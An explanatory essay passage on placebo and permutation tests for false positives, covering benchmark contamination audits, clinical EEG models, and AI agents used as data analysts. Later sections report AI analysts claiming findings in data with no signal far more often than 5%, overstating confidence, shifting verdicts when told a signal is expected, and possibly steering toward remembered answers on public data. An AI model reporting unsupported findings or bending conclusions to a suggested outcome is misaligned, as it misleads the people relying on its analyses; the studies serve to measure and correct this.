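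The correction still needs an exchangeability assumption, but now it concerns which items are annotated. The annotated items must have the same errors, on average, as the rest, and choosing them at random ensures this. With random choice, all nine tests in the package kept a false-positive rate close to 5% across 2,046 simulated scenarios each. They did worse when the choice was not random. The paired t-test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and repeated-measures analysis of variance were the most robust to mild departures from random choice. Arawjo's list of robust tests does not include tests for independent groups, such as Welch's t-test and the Mann-Whitney test. It also leaves out the Friedman test, although that test compares repeated measures.

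Evaluators often depart substantially from random selection, because having people check answers that look fine seems wasteful. Suppose a model judge passes 70% of the answers from each of two systems, when 60% deserve to pass in both cases. People check only answers that look suspicious because they are unusually long, 100 from each system. They find that the judge wrongly passed 30% of those from system A and 10% of those from system B. Subtracting these error rates from the judge's pass rates gives corrected rates of 40% for A and 60% for B. With 1,000 answers per system, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so B's false 20-point lead looks highly significant. The uncorrected pass rates would have correctly shown no difference.

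If both systems answer the same questions and people annotate the same ones for each system, some of this error cancels, which is probably why the paired tests are more robust. It cancels only to the extent that the selection rule picks out the same kind of mistake in both. The package checks whether the annotated items look like a random sample, but Arawjo warns that such checks can't catch everything.

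### When the label is also the data set

Some labels coincide with a whole data source. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* tests whether a simple classifier can tell which of two data sets a brain recording came from, using the output of each of five pretrained models. The classifier does so perfectly for every model, with an AUROC that stays at 1.000 after the study compresses the model's output to 50 dimensions and after it balances the samples. Shuffling the data-set labels lowers the average AUROC to between 0.488 and 0.506, about what guessing would give.

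The placebo test thus works as intended, and the recordings clearly differ. But the two data sets differ in equipment, processing, country, population and mix of diagnoses all at once, so the study claims only that the models' output reveals which data set a recording came from, not anything about the site or the people. One of the models also separated two Western data sets perfectly, so the result is not limited to comparisons between Western and Korean patients.

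If all the patients came from one data set and all the healthy people from another, a classifier could separate them perfectly without detecting any disease, and a comparison with shuffled labels would make the evidence look overwhelming. The study avoids this by training and testing each diagnostic classifier within a single data set.

Shuffled labels are also a weak baseline for claims about what a model has learned. On seizure detection, one pretrained model reached an AUROC of 0.793, far above the 0.5 expected from shuffled labels, but the same model with random weights reached 0.691. About two thirds of the gain over 0.5 therefore required no pretraining, though anyone relying on a placebo test of the labels would have attributed the whole gain to the pretrained model.

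### Tasks and answers that go missing

Random assignment guarantees that units are exchangeable when they are assigned, but the analyst may not end up with data on all of them. In METR's follow-up to its developer trial, some developers were less likely to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI.

In an invented example, AI has no effect on speed, half of the tasks take one hour, and the other half take three. Developers finish every task when they may use AI but abandon half of the long ones when they may not. The finished tasks average 2 hours with AI and 1 hour 40 minutes without it, so AI appears to slow the work by 20%. If AI really did speed developers up, the same abandonment would hide part of the gain, which fits METR's view that the true speedup is probably larger than its raw estimates.

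A placebo test on the finished tasks would pass, because shuffling mixes the long tasks evenly into both groups. A faithful rerun would start from all the assigned tasks, redraw the assignment and let the developers decide again what to abandon, but nobody can do that last step.

Models also leave tasks unfinished. In the main audit by Opoku and Banahene, a limit on answer length cut off about a quarter of one model's answers to the mathematics questions. When they scored every cut-off answer as right or wrong in whichever way would distort the comparison most, the advantage of the public wording could lie anywhere from −24.5 to +25.8 points, a range they call too wide to support a conclusion. Rerunning the model with a higher limit cut off almost no answers and gave an advantage of 0.8 points. Evaluators can usually recover missing data by rerunning a model, which is rarely possible with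 people.

### Do scientists who adopt AI publish more?

In some studies, people's own choices determine their labels. A 2026 dispute over whether language models make scientists more productive is partly about what a placebo test can show in that situation. The original study treated each author as an adopter from the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts as AI-assisted, and found that adopters' output then rose relative to other authors' output.

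Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet objected that this way of dating adoption produces a rise by itself. Their argument appears in the reply by the original authors, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. The month before the first flag is by definition a month without a flag, and months without a flag tend to be months with few papers. Suppose an author's monthly output follows a Poisson distribution with average λ, and the detector flags each paper with probability *p*, regardless of what is in it. Months without a flag then average λ(1 − *p*) papers. After the first flag, output returns to λ, so log output appears to rise by

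−log(1 − *p*)

The detector flagged 14.7% of papers under its looser threshold. With *p* = 14.7%, this is 0.16, an apparent gain of 17%. Authors whose papers are never flagged have the same low average in every month, so comparing adopters with them does not remove the jump. To demonstrate this, the critics replaced the detector with flags that carried no information about AI use, some based on keywords and some random, and got a similar rise.

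Their placebo repeats the step that turns flags into adoption dates. This is necessary because, if they had shuffled the finished adoption dates among the authors, the dates would no longer have followed low-output months. The placebo would then have shown no rise, and the original analysis would have passed the test.

Kusumegi and colleagues accept that the artefact exists but dispute its size. The size depends on how often the flag fires, and the critics' flags fired at different rates from the detector. With a random flag set to the detector's rate, the detector's estimate was higher than the random flag's by 0.12 on the log scale under the looser threshold (95% interval 0.07 to 0.17) and by 0.18 under the stricter one (0.12 to 0.24), or about 13% and 20%. They argue that even this comparison is conservative, because random flags, like the detector, pick out prolific authors and so capture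 some of any real rise in output caused by AI. That argument applies only if AI does raise output.

The matching is still imperfect because it sets only the average rate. A detector may flag some authors' style far more often than others', and the artefact is larger for those authors than the average rate implies. A second comparison matched the size of the jump in the adoption month and used all earlier months as the baseline. It left smaller differences of 0.10 and 0.13.

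Kusumegi and colleagues also tried four designs that the artefact cannot bias. In the simplest, they identified adopters from flags in 2023 and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17% or 25%, depending on the threshold. The same comparison on data from before ChatGPT gave changes of −0.9% and 0.0%. This design has no control group for the same period, so a general rise in submissions would count as an effect. In another design, the comparison group included authors who had not yet adopted, who have the same low baseline month as adopters. The estimated gain was about 7%.

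There is fairly good evidence that how adoption is dated does not by itself produce the whole association, though it comes from researchers defending their own study. Kusumegi and colleagues make no claim about whether AI caused the rise. Who adopts AI, and when, is not random, so none of their estimates is causal. A scientist who has just hired two students, for example, may both publish more and start using a language model. Data from before ChatGPT cannot rule this out, because a flag in 2021 is a detector error, unrelated to an author's reasons for adopting AI.

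### Shuffling within groups

When an analyst knows what the labels are related to, a restricted shuffle can preserve that relationship. Suppose each set in the old-and-new example has 600 items, and the model answers 80% of easy items and 50% of hard ones correctly. The old set has 400 easy and 200 hard items, so the model scores 70% on it. The new set has 300 of each, so the model scores 65%. If the analyst shuffles the labels only among easy items and only among hard items, every shuffled "old" group again has 400 easy and 200 hard items. The shuffled groups then differ by 5 points on average, so the real difference of 5 points is typical of the shuffled differences.

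This assumes that items with the same difficulty rating are exchangeable, which is a strong assumption when the ratings are imperfect. If the ratings put one item in five in the wrong group, the average shuffled difference drops to about 1.8 points, and the remaining 3.2 points still look like an effect of exposure. Human ratings may also miss what makes a question hard for a model. Opoku and Banahene point out that human judgements of difficulty cannot bound the gap for a particular model.

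Shuffling within groups also requires both labels to occur in each group. If all old items were easy and all new ones hard, shuffling within each difficulty group would change nothing, and the data could not separate the effect of age from that of difficulty. An unrestricted shuffle could still produce a small p-value, but it would be misleading because difficulty might explain the difference.

Shuffling whole clusters, such as all the records of one person, corrects for dependence within clusters but assumes that the clusters are exchangeable. Suppose ten people each wrote a batch of items, and five batches are old and five new. If the people who wrote the new batches tend to write harder questions, shuffling batches does not correct for that. Shuffling clusters also limits how small the p-value can be. There are 252 ways to choose the five old batches, so the smallest two-sided p-value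 is 2/252, or 0.008. With three batches on each side there are only 20 ways, and the p-value cannot fall below 0.10. With one data set per label, as in the comparison of brain recordings, there are two ways and the p-value is always 1, however many recordings each data set contains.

### Conditional permutation

With several related variables, or continuous ones, groups soon become too small to shuffle labels within. A conditional permutation test instead draws new labels from an estimate of how the labels depend on those variables. In the benchmark example, an easy item would be more likely than a hard one to receive the label "old" in each placebo run. The method assumes the analyst has measured every variable that matters and estimated the dependence correctly.

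*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) shows how much such a placebo can change a conclusion. The study saved copies of small neural networks during training and tested whether measurements of a copy's internal state help find a copy from a separate training run that will react the same way when the training settings change. Fifteen measurements improved the matching by 16.1% over using only the network's loss and the size of its weights.

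But the fifteen measurements are themselves related to loss and weight size. Truong therefore split each measurement into the part a regression predicts from those two quantities and the part left over, and shuffled only the leftover part between runs. The resulting placebo measurements keep their relation to loss and weight size but lose any other information they might contain. In 30% of the placebo runs, these measurements improved the matching by at least 16.1%. An unrestricted shuffle would have destroyed both parts, making the placebo measurements pure noise and the test easier to pass.

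Truong reviews two results on methods of this kind. For the standard conditional permutation test, statisticians have proved that the excess in the false-positive rate is no larger than the error in the estimated dependence. Shuffling within bins of a continuous variable is only approximately valid, and the quality of the approximation depends on how the analyst draws the bins. Truong's placebo does not exactly meet the conditions of either result, so Truong also planted signals of known strength to check that the test could detect them. The test detected them only when they were considerably stronger than the comparable signal in the real measurements, so its negative result does not rule out a weaker real signal.

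### Bounds on the remaining bias

If an analyst can't remove a bias, it may still be possible to limit it. Opoku and Banahene write the observed advantage of the public wording as

Δ = τ + *b*

where τ is the part due to exposure and *b* is the gap that rewriting alone would have produced. Nobody can observe *b*, because it belongs to a model that never saw the benchmark. They estimate a similar gap from private control questions instead, and assume that the two gaps differ by at most a stated radius ρ. If the interval for Δ runs from *L* to *U*, and the interval for the control gap from *L*_C to *U*_C, then τ lies between

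*L* − *U*_C − ρ and *U* − *L*_C + ρ

Suppose an audit finds an advantage of 2 to 12 points, the control gap lies between −3 and 5 points, and ρ is 2 points. The effect of exposure then lies between −5 and 17 points, so an advantage that looked significant no longer establishes contamination.

The guarantee depends on the radius. In simulations where the two gaps really differed by 5 points, the interval contained the true τ 44.5% of the time with a radius of zero, 93% with 2.5 points and almost always with 5 points. The data cannot show which radius is right. Opoku and Banahene fixed a list of radii before seeing their results and report the conclusion for each, with 2 points as the main radius.

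This caution reduces the audit's power. The audit's rule for claiming contamination requires both the observed advantage and the bounded exposure effect to exclude zero. The rule detected a planted 10-point advantage in only 5% of simulated audits on GSM8K and 11% on ARC, whereas the observed advantage alone excluded zero in 96% on GSM8K and 100% on ARC. Larger control sets help, but the audit used only 60 control questions for mathematics and 40 for science.

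Making the two sides of a comparison alike can also remove the effect being measured. Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on the public wording of 100 mathematics questions. Relative to untouched questions, accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 points on unseen rewrites of the same questions. A comparison between the two wordings would therefore show only 6 of the 25 points. Rewriting a question keeps its content the same, so the comparison misses whatever a model has learned about that content. Using new questions instead would detect more of the contamination but bring back the differences in difficulty.

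### Randomising before the data exist

The most reliable fix is to assign the labels at random. A benchmark's makers could write 4,000 questions, publish 2,000 chosen at random, and keep the rest private. Before publication, the two sets would then differ only by chance, which the p-value accounts for. A later comparison of the sets would show a significant difference 5% of the time for a model that gained nothing from publication, and about 92% of the time for a model that gained 5 points. DyePack, an earlier proposal cited by Opoku and Banahene, similarly adds random markers to a benchmark before release so that evaluators can detect models trained on it.

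This does not help with benchmarks that are already public, but their makers sometimes introduced usable randomness unintentionally. If the order of the questions in the published file is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should assign that order no higher probability than any other. Opoku and Banahene describe another method that tests this, and they recommend it to anyone who wants positive evidence of contamination. It assumes that the questions are exchangeable, which is far more plausible than assuming that rewrites are as easy as originals. However, it needs the model's probabilities, which many companies do not release.

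Random assignment also doesn't settle what the comparison measures. Training on some questions can help a model with similar ones, so a comparison between published and unpublished questions misses any help that both kinds receive equally. When Opoku and Banahene trained two small models on half of a question bank, the advantage of the public wording was not concentrated in that half. For the question about scientists, a trial could offer AI tools to a random half of them. It would have to group everyone by whether they were offered the tools, because grouping them by use would bring back self-selection.

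### Selective and imprecise placebo tests

Checks that use a substitute outcome, population or treatment can detect confounding that shuffled labels miss, but a reader learns little from them if the researcher reports only those that passed. A researcher can think of many such checks for any study and has a reason to leave out the ones that fail. If an analysis is biased enough that each of ten independent checks fails half the time, there is still about a 95% chance that at least three will pass, which is enough to look convincing in a paper. If the researcher registers the list of checks beforehand, readers can see which ones were left out.

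A placebo test can also pass because it is too imprecise to detect a false effect. In one of four designs, Kusumegi and colleagues relate an author's output to the share of the author's recent papers that the detector flagged. Under the stricter threshold, the coefficient is 0.071 with a p-value below 0.001. The placebo coefficient, from data before ChatGPT, is −0.101 with a p-value of 0.15, which they describe as null. That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.07, as large as the real coefficient. The placebo does rule out a false gain of 0.071, but only because its estimate happens to be negative. An estimate of exactly zero would have looked like a better result, but its 95% interval would have run from about −0.14 to 0.14, which includes 0.071.

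The opposite mistake is to treat an imprecise check as exact. For one model in the audit by Opoku and Banahene, accuracy on the 40 science control questions was 8.8 points lower in the first version than in the rewrites, with an interval from about −20 to 2. If an analyst subtracted −8.8 as a known bias, the model would appear to gain between 5 and 15 points from exposure, but the data are consistent with no gain once the interval is included.

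In the example with old and new items, the evaluator could run a model that finished training before either set existed. If that model also scores 70% and 65%, its gap reflects the difference in difficulty. With 200 items per set, however, the gap will be non-significant 81% of the time, and an evaluator who looks only for significance will then conclude that the sets are equally hard. An 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about 1,400 items per set. With fewer, the confidence interval for the older model's gap is still useful because it shows whether a difference in difficulty could be large enough to explain the newer model's gap.

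## Where placebo tests fail because the analyst's choices were not random

Randomly assigning labels answers one objection to placebo tests, but a full-search placebo still requires someone to specify what the analyst would have done with data nobody has seen. Supporters of placebo tests say a written rule for the analyst's choices solves this problem. Critics reply that analysts seldom follow such a rule, and that a rule written afterwards may not match what the analyst would have done.

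### The rule for choosing sets the rate

The evaluator in the earlier example compares two equally good models on a whole test set and on two random halves of it. Each of these three specifications has a false-positive rate of 5%, and so does picking one at random. Reporting the most significant result raises the rate to about 11.5%, as calculated earlier, while claiming a difference only when all three results are significant lowers it to about 0.1%. The false-positive rate therefore depends on how the evaluator chooses among the specifications and combines their results, as well as on which specifications are available.

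The table adds two rules. Its last column shows the result of applying each rule to the earlier data (*z* = 1.4 and 1.5 for the halves, 2.05 for the whole set).

| How the evaluator chooses | False-positive rate | Correct p-value for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Always test the whole set | 5% | 0.04 |
| Draw lots among the three | 5% | 0.04, 0.13 or 0.16 |
| Test the whole set and one half named beforehand, report the better result | 8.3% | 0.07 |
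| Test the whole set if the halves point the same way, otherwise the half with the larger gap | 9.75% | 0.08 |
| Test all three, report the best result | 11.5% | 0.094 |
| Claim a difference only if all three are significant | 0.1% | No claim |

A placebo test therefore measures the false-positive rate of the search procedure it simulates, which may not be the one the evaluator used. If the evaluator would have stopped after testing the whole set and one half, a placebo that takes the best of three results overstates the rate. If the evaluator also tried ten random splits and forgot to mention them, the true rate is about 41%, and the same placebo badly understates it. The placebo runs look equally sound in both cases, so they don't reveal either error.

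### Choices that depend on the data without a search

Under the fourth rule in the table, the evaluator runs only one test. An evaluator might defend this rule by saying that the halves can be pooled if they agree but should be examined separately if they don't. The evaluator in the example sees results in the same direction in both halves, tests the whole set, gets *p* = 0.04, and can truthfully say that they ran no other test.

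But the false-positive rate under this rule is almost twice the nominal 5%. When no difference exists, the gaps in the two halves have opposite signs half of the time. The larger gap is significant in 9.75% of those cases, which contributes 4.875 percentage points to the rate. The whole set is significant in 5% of data sets, and the halves agree in nearly all of those, which contributes another 4.875 points.

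*The Garden of Forking Paths*, a 2013 paper by the statistician Andrew Gelman and the psychologist Eric Loken, argues that even when researchers run a single, sensible analysis, the p-value is wrong if they would have run a different one had the data come out differently. Gelman and Loken were answering researchers who felt accused of fishing for results, and accepted that many such researchers had not.

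In symbols, let *y* be the actual data and φ(*y*) the choices an analyst makes after seeing them. The test statistic is then *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), and the correct p-value is

P[*T*(*y*\*; φ(*y*\*)) ≥ *T*(*y*; φ(*y*))]

where *y*\* stands for data that could have arisen if the null hypothesis were true. A fixed-pipeline placebo computes *T*(*y*\*; φ(*y*)) instead. It carries over the choices the analyst made for the real data, when the formula needs the choices the analyst would have made for the placebo data.

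The difficulty is that φ exists only in the analyst's head. The analyst can report φ(*y*), which actually happened, but φ(*y*\*) concerns data sets the analyst never saw. Asking the analyst doesn't help much, because people who have found a good reason for a choice tend to think they would have made it whatever the data had shown.

### Why nobody reruns a person 200 times

One could try to observe φ(*y*\*) by giving the analyst placebo data and watching what they do. But the analyst will remember the real data, and after a few data sets with nothing to find, a sensible person will start to expect nothing and search less.

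A partial remedy is to hide the real data among placebo sets before the analyst sees any of them. With 19 placebo sets and one real one, the real set has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the strongest result if the label has no effect. If it does produce the strongest result, the p-value of 0.05 is valid even though the analyst knows most of the sets are fake, because that knowledge affects all 20 equally. However, this method does not measure the false-positive rate of an analyst who believes the data are real and hopes to publish.

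Placebo runs with human analysts would also take too long to be practical. *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) cites an estimate that 164 human teams spent about 27 person-years testing six hypotheses about financial markets, or roughly two months per team. At that pace, 200 placebo runs would take one team about 33 years.

Gao and Xiao used 150 AI analysts for the same kind of task. The median first analysis took 53 minutes and cost $3.17, so 200 placebo runs would cost about $630. Each session starts without any memory of the others, so an AI analyst can be given placebo data hundreds of times without learning that the data are fake, provided the sessions are properly separated. In trial runs, agents could look at each other's results through a shared file system, so Gao and Xiao isolated every agent in its own container.

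### AI analysts on data with no signal

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured how often AI analysts report a finding when there is none. In a standard finance task, an agent receives 700 months of simulated returns on an asset and eight series that might predict them. It can build any forecasting model, with at most 40 calls to run code or log a specification. It then states whether its model will forecast later returns better than the historical average does.

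Because Liu generated the data, we know that none of the eight series had any relation to future returns in 110 samples. For comparison, Liu ran a conventional regression test on the same samples. The test checks the eight series and the asset's own average return over the past year, and uses the Holm method, a refinement of the Bonferroni correction, to adjust for making nine tests.

| Analyst | Outperformance claimed in null samples | Outperformance claimed when one series explains 1% of the variation in returns |
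|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% |
| Adjusted regression test | 8% | 56% |

The regression test counts as making a claim when it rejects the hypothesis of no predictability. It did so in 8% of samples, or about nine out of 110, which is compatible with a true rate of 5%. The samples were also somewhat unlucky, since at least one series looked significant before the adjustment in 51% of the 80 null samples that Liu checked, compared with 39% in a much larger simulation.

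The agents' rates are far higher, but the agents had no 5% rule to follow. Their instructions let each agent decide how much evidence was enough, so Liu describes the rates as the agents' implicit thresholds.

A lower threshold catches more real signals but also produces more false positives. Liu therefore loosened the regression test until its false-positive rate matched each agent's, then compared the share of real signals each detected. The three commercial agents showed no clear advantage over the test. Their detection rates differed from the test's by −10 to +11 percentage points, depending on how Liu calibrated it, and every interval included zero. Qwen3-32B did clearly worse than the test. The design favours the test, because the only real signal in the data is a single straight-line relationship, which the test looks for directly. An agent's ability to find more complicated patterns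 could not improve its results.

### Giving the agents a threshold

Liu then added a sentence to the instructions telling the agents to claim outperformance only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every specification they had evaluated. Liu also reran Sol and Terra without the sentence, in case their developer had changed the models in the meantime, so their starting rates differ slightly from those above.

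| Agent | False positives, no rule | False positives, 5% rule | Detections, no rule | Detections, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

Across the three agents, 100 verdicts on null samples changed from a claim to no claim, and none changed the other way. With the same tools and data, the agents' false-positive rate fell from several times the nominal 5% to 5% or lower, purely because of a change in how they decided what to report.

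With the rule, Opus's claims of outperformance were much stronger evidence that the signal existed. Opus was about 15 times as likely to claim outperformance when the signal existed as when it didn't, compared with 2.2 times without the rule. The ratio with the rule could be as low as 6 or as high as 45, because the interval for the false-positive rate runs from 1% to 8%. Opus detected 45% of signals, about as many as the roughly 39% that a regression test with the same false-positive rate would detect.

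Sol and Terra seem to have overcorrected. A regression test with a 1% false-positive rate detects about 25% of the signals, but Sol detected 6% and Terra 15%. The instruction gives a threshold but leaves each agent to decide how to account for its own search, and the agents evidently did so differently. An evaluator who gives an AI analyst such an instruction still has to measure the resulting false-positive rate.

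Analysts can also replace the agent's final decision with a fixed test. In an exploratory analysis, Liu applied such a test to the agents' forecasts on 360 later months that they had never seen. At most 5% of the null samples passed, and the test detected 25% to 28% of the signals for the commercial agents. The test's false-positive rate doesn't depend on how the agent searched, so nobody has to simulate the search. However, the test has less power because it cannot use the data that the agent searched.

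### Does an agent treat placebo data like real data?

A placebo p-value is valid only if the analyst handles the real data and the placebo data in exactly the same way. A person who has seen the real data fails this condition. An AI analyst starts each session afresh, but it can also fail the condition because it may have read about the real data in training.

METR's developer trial is an example, because its data and the 19% slowdown it found are public. An AI analyst that recognises the data might keep trying analyses until one shows a slowdown. With shuffled labels, it has no remembered answer to aim for. The placebo runs could then give a false-positive rate of 5%, even though the real run would have reported a slowdown whether or not there was one. Recognition is a realistic possibility, since Liu found that Opus could recall some historical stock-market returns without using any tools.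 For the experiments, Liu removed the names of the series, rescaled them and sometimes reversed their signs. An evaluator could disguise real and shuffled data in the same way and check whether the agent still reaches the same conclusion about the real data.

Shuffled labels can also contradict the rest of the data. Becker and colleagues recorded how long developers spent prompting an AI system. If that column stays in the file, many tasks relabeled "AI disallowed" will show minutes of AI use. An attentive agent may conclude that the labels are corrupt and refuse to report a difference, which would lower the placebo rate for a reason that doesn't apply to the real analysis. The evaluator has to remove such columns from both the real and shuffled versions.

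Placebo data can contain patterns that the real data lack. In an earlier version of the experiment, Liu built returns by resampling stretches of errors from a real financial series. This added a signal to data that were meant to have none, because some forecasting models matched repeated sequences and used them to predict the next return. The same sequences recurred in the later months, so even the test on unseen data could not reveal the problem. Liu based the main error rates on samples without this flaw.

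An AI analyst can reach different verdicts on the same data. Liu ran each agent three times on 20 of the null samples. All three verdicts matched in 80% of the samples for Opus, 85% for Sol and 70% for Terra, but in only 45% for Qwen3-32B. This variation is harmless if the evaluator runs the agent once on the real data and once on each placebo set, because it affects all the runs alike. The problem arises when someone runs the agent three times and keeps the verdict they like. Terra's verdicts differed on 30% of the samples, and in each of those, one or two of the three verdicts were claims. Reporting a claim whenever at least one run produced it would therefore raise Terra's false-positive rate by 10 to 20 percentage points over a single run. A full-search placebo has to repeat those extra runs too.

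Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues propose a screen for real data that needs fewer resources in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. They make reasonable changes to the input and check whether an agent can still tell signal from noise. On synthetic data, where they controlled the strength of the signal, the results of the checks tracked that strength. They then applied the checks to 11 real data sets analysed by OpenAI's Codex and found that in six, a positive conclusion was not well supported, although a single run might have produced one.

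Six out of 11 shows how often one run can look more convincing than the agent's overall behaviour justifies. It is not a false-positive rate, since nobody knows which of those conclusions are wrong. The agent's own confidence is a poor substitute for such checks. Rewolinski and colleagues found that it poorly matched the stability of the conclusions, and Liu found something similar. When Opus claimed outperformance, it gave its model, on average, a 59% chance of beating the historical average, but the model did so 41% of the time. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 54% and 8%.

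### Can an agent stand in for a person?

When an AI agent did the original analysis, rerunning that agent on placebo data tests the same analyst that made the original choices. But people still do most published analyses. An evaluator who used an agent to estimate human analysts' false-positive rates would have to assume that the agent makes the same choices they would.

In their study of immigration and support for the welfare state, Miao and colleagues found that AI agents naturally capture much of the variation among human researchers. The agents' reports reached opposing conclusions, yet 86% passed an independent methodological review by AI, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. A reader who sees only the final reports would therefore have trouble telling which analyses came from a search.

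In the market study, all 150 agents that Gao and Xiao ran fitted a straight-line trend over time. None measured relative changes from one period to the next, although human teams often did, and this choice accounted for much of the spread in the human results. Gao and Xiao also describe a separate experiment in which 158 runs of GPT-5.2 on the human teams' data concentrated on a narrow set of analyses. A placebo test with such agents would miss any false positives that come from methods only people use.

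Agents also respond to criticism differently from human analysts. Several rounds of feedback reduced the spread of the human teams' estimates by 47%, while written reviews from other AI agents left the spread of the agents' estimates essentially unchanged. But when the agents saw the five highest-rated reports, 62 of the 87 agents that had used one method to measure market efficiency switched to another method used in those reports. People revise their analyses after talking to colleagues and referees, so a simulated search that includes this stage would probably differ from a human one.

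Matching the spread of a whole group would not be enough, because the formula requires the choices of one particular analyst. Gao and Xiao cite a study of 73 research teams in which the teams' observable characteristics explained only 4% of the variation in their results. An agent told to act like a political scientist with ten years' experience may therefore have little in common with any particular political scientist with that experience.

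Agents may also make different statistical errors. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates an analyst's ability to reach correct conclusions from its ability to resist pressure towards a preferred one. People who study researcher degrees of freedom usually assume the first ability and worry about the second, but both are in doubt for AI analysts. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 425 tasks drawn from published economics and biology papers and from biostatistics teaching materials. Each task gives an agent a question and a data set and lets it choose the test. In one task, on the relation between mutations and tumour purity, GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme values that could distort the result, ran an ordinary linear regression anyway, and reported a highly significant association. A rank-based test found none.

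Such errors raise an agent's false-positive rate even if it never searches for a preferred result. They don't necessarily make the agent unlike a person, since people often choose invalid tests too, as in the cross-validation studies that Zeng and colleagues checked. But an agent can stand in for a person only if both make similar errors on similar data. The benchmark doesn't test this, because it compares agents with a reference answer instead of with other analysts.

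### When the choice goes with the analyst

Sorting AI analysts' runs by their recorded choices is an unreliable way to find which choice produces the most claims, because the runs also differ in which analyst made the choice.

Gao and Xiao gave 100 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 based on Claude Opus 4.6 the task of judging whether markets had become more efficient, and found that each model consistently favored certain methods. 87% of the Sonnet agents measured autocorrelation, which is how closely successive price changes are related, while every Opus agent used a variance ratio, which compares how much prices vary over longer and shorter periods. The Sonnet agents usually used daily data and untransformed values. The Opus agents tended to use logarithms, and used monthly data 28% of the time.

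A comparison between autocorrelation and variance ratios is therefore largely a comparison between Sonnet and Opus. Any gap could come from the measure, the logarithms, the monthly data, or something else the two models do differently. Adjusting for the model doesn't solve this, because no Opus agent used autocorrelation. The same problem arises when all the old test items are easy and all the new ones are hard.

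In an invented example, agents based on model A claim a difference in 40% of null data sets, whatever method they use, and agents based on model B do so in 10%. Each model runs 100 times, and model A drops outliers in 90 of its runs while model B drops them in 10. A difference is claimed in 37% of the 100 runs that dropped outliers (36 from A and one from B) and in 13% of the 100 that kept them. Dropping outliers appears to almost triple the false-positive rate, although it has no effect, because most of the runs that dropped them used model A.

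The problem is harder to see with human analysts. A researcher who prefers a certain estimator may also be more sceptical, better trained or more eager for a result, and the data seldom include these traits.

### Randomising the analyst's leaning

An experimenter can avoid this confusion by randomly choosing what each AI analyst is told to expect, or by giving every analyst all versions of the instructions. Liu used the second method and had each of the three commercial agents analyse the same 160 samples three times, once with neutral instructions, once with an added sentence saying that earlier research pointed to a real signal, and once with an added sentence saying that such signals were very unlikely.

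| Agent | Told a signal is unlikely | Neutral | Told a signal is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The percentages show how often each agent claimed outperformance. They are not false-positive rates, because most of the samples contained a real signal, but Liu reports that the encouraging sentence made claims more frequent in the null samples too. The data were identical in all three columns, so the sentence must have caused any differences beyond random variation between runs.

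These samples came from the flawed version of the experiment, in which some models exploited repeated sequences. Terra did so in 19 neutral runs and 17 encouraged ones, but in only five discouraged ones. Liu kept those runs because the sentence had influenced which runs were affected, so removing them could create a new bias. Liu then recoded them in whichever way would shrink the effect most, which reduced the gap between Terra's encouraged and discouraged runs from 53 to 42 points.

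Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They gave two coding agents either a default or a biased prompt. The first agent found support for the hypothesis in two of 20 runs with the default prompt and five of 20 with the biased one, and the second agent's count rose from three to four. Neither increase is distinguishable from chance. But with 20 runs per condition, the experiment would often miss even a rise from 10% to 40%, so it doesn't contradict Liu's result. The two experiments also used different tasks and prompts, and prompt strength made a large difference in the study by Bertran and colleagues.

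Randomising the leaning shows how much a particular instruction changes the verdicts of particular agents on particular data, but not which analyst choice is responsible. Suppose an encouraging sentence raises the share of runs that drop outliers from 20% to 60%, and the share that claim a difference from 10% to 22%. If the sentence worked only by making agents drop outliers, then dropping them would raise the chance of a claim by 12/40, or 30 percentage points. But the sentence may also make agents accept weaker evidence, try more models or stop sooner. The experimenter randomised only the sentence, not these responses, so the calculation attributes all their effects to dropping outliers.

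Alizadeh and colleagues tracked how often two agents made each of 193 separate decisions. Under the biased prompt, the frequency changed for 109 of these decisions in the first agent and 68 in the second. Many of the changes are small enough to be chance, since a single run out of 20 shifts a frequency by five percentage points. The two agents' changes were uncorrelated (*r* = −0.03). If the prompt did alter how the agents worked, it altered each differently, so a finding about how one agent reached a biased conclusion would not apply to the other.

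To measure the effect of a single choice, the experimenter has to randomise that choice. For instance, half of the Opus agents could be told to measure autocorrelation and the other half to use a variance ratio. The difference between the groups would then show the effect of the measure, given Opus's other tendencies. It would not show how often Opus reports false positives when it makes its own choices. Like the evaluator who draws lots among three valid tests, an agent that receives its specification at random has a false-positive rate of 5% if it simply reports the result. The excess above 5% comes from letting the data influence the choice, which randomisation prevents.
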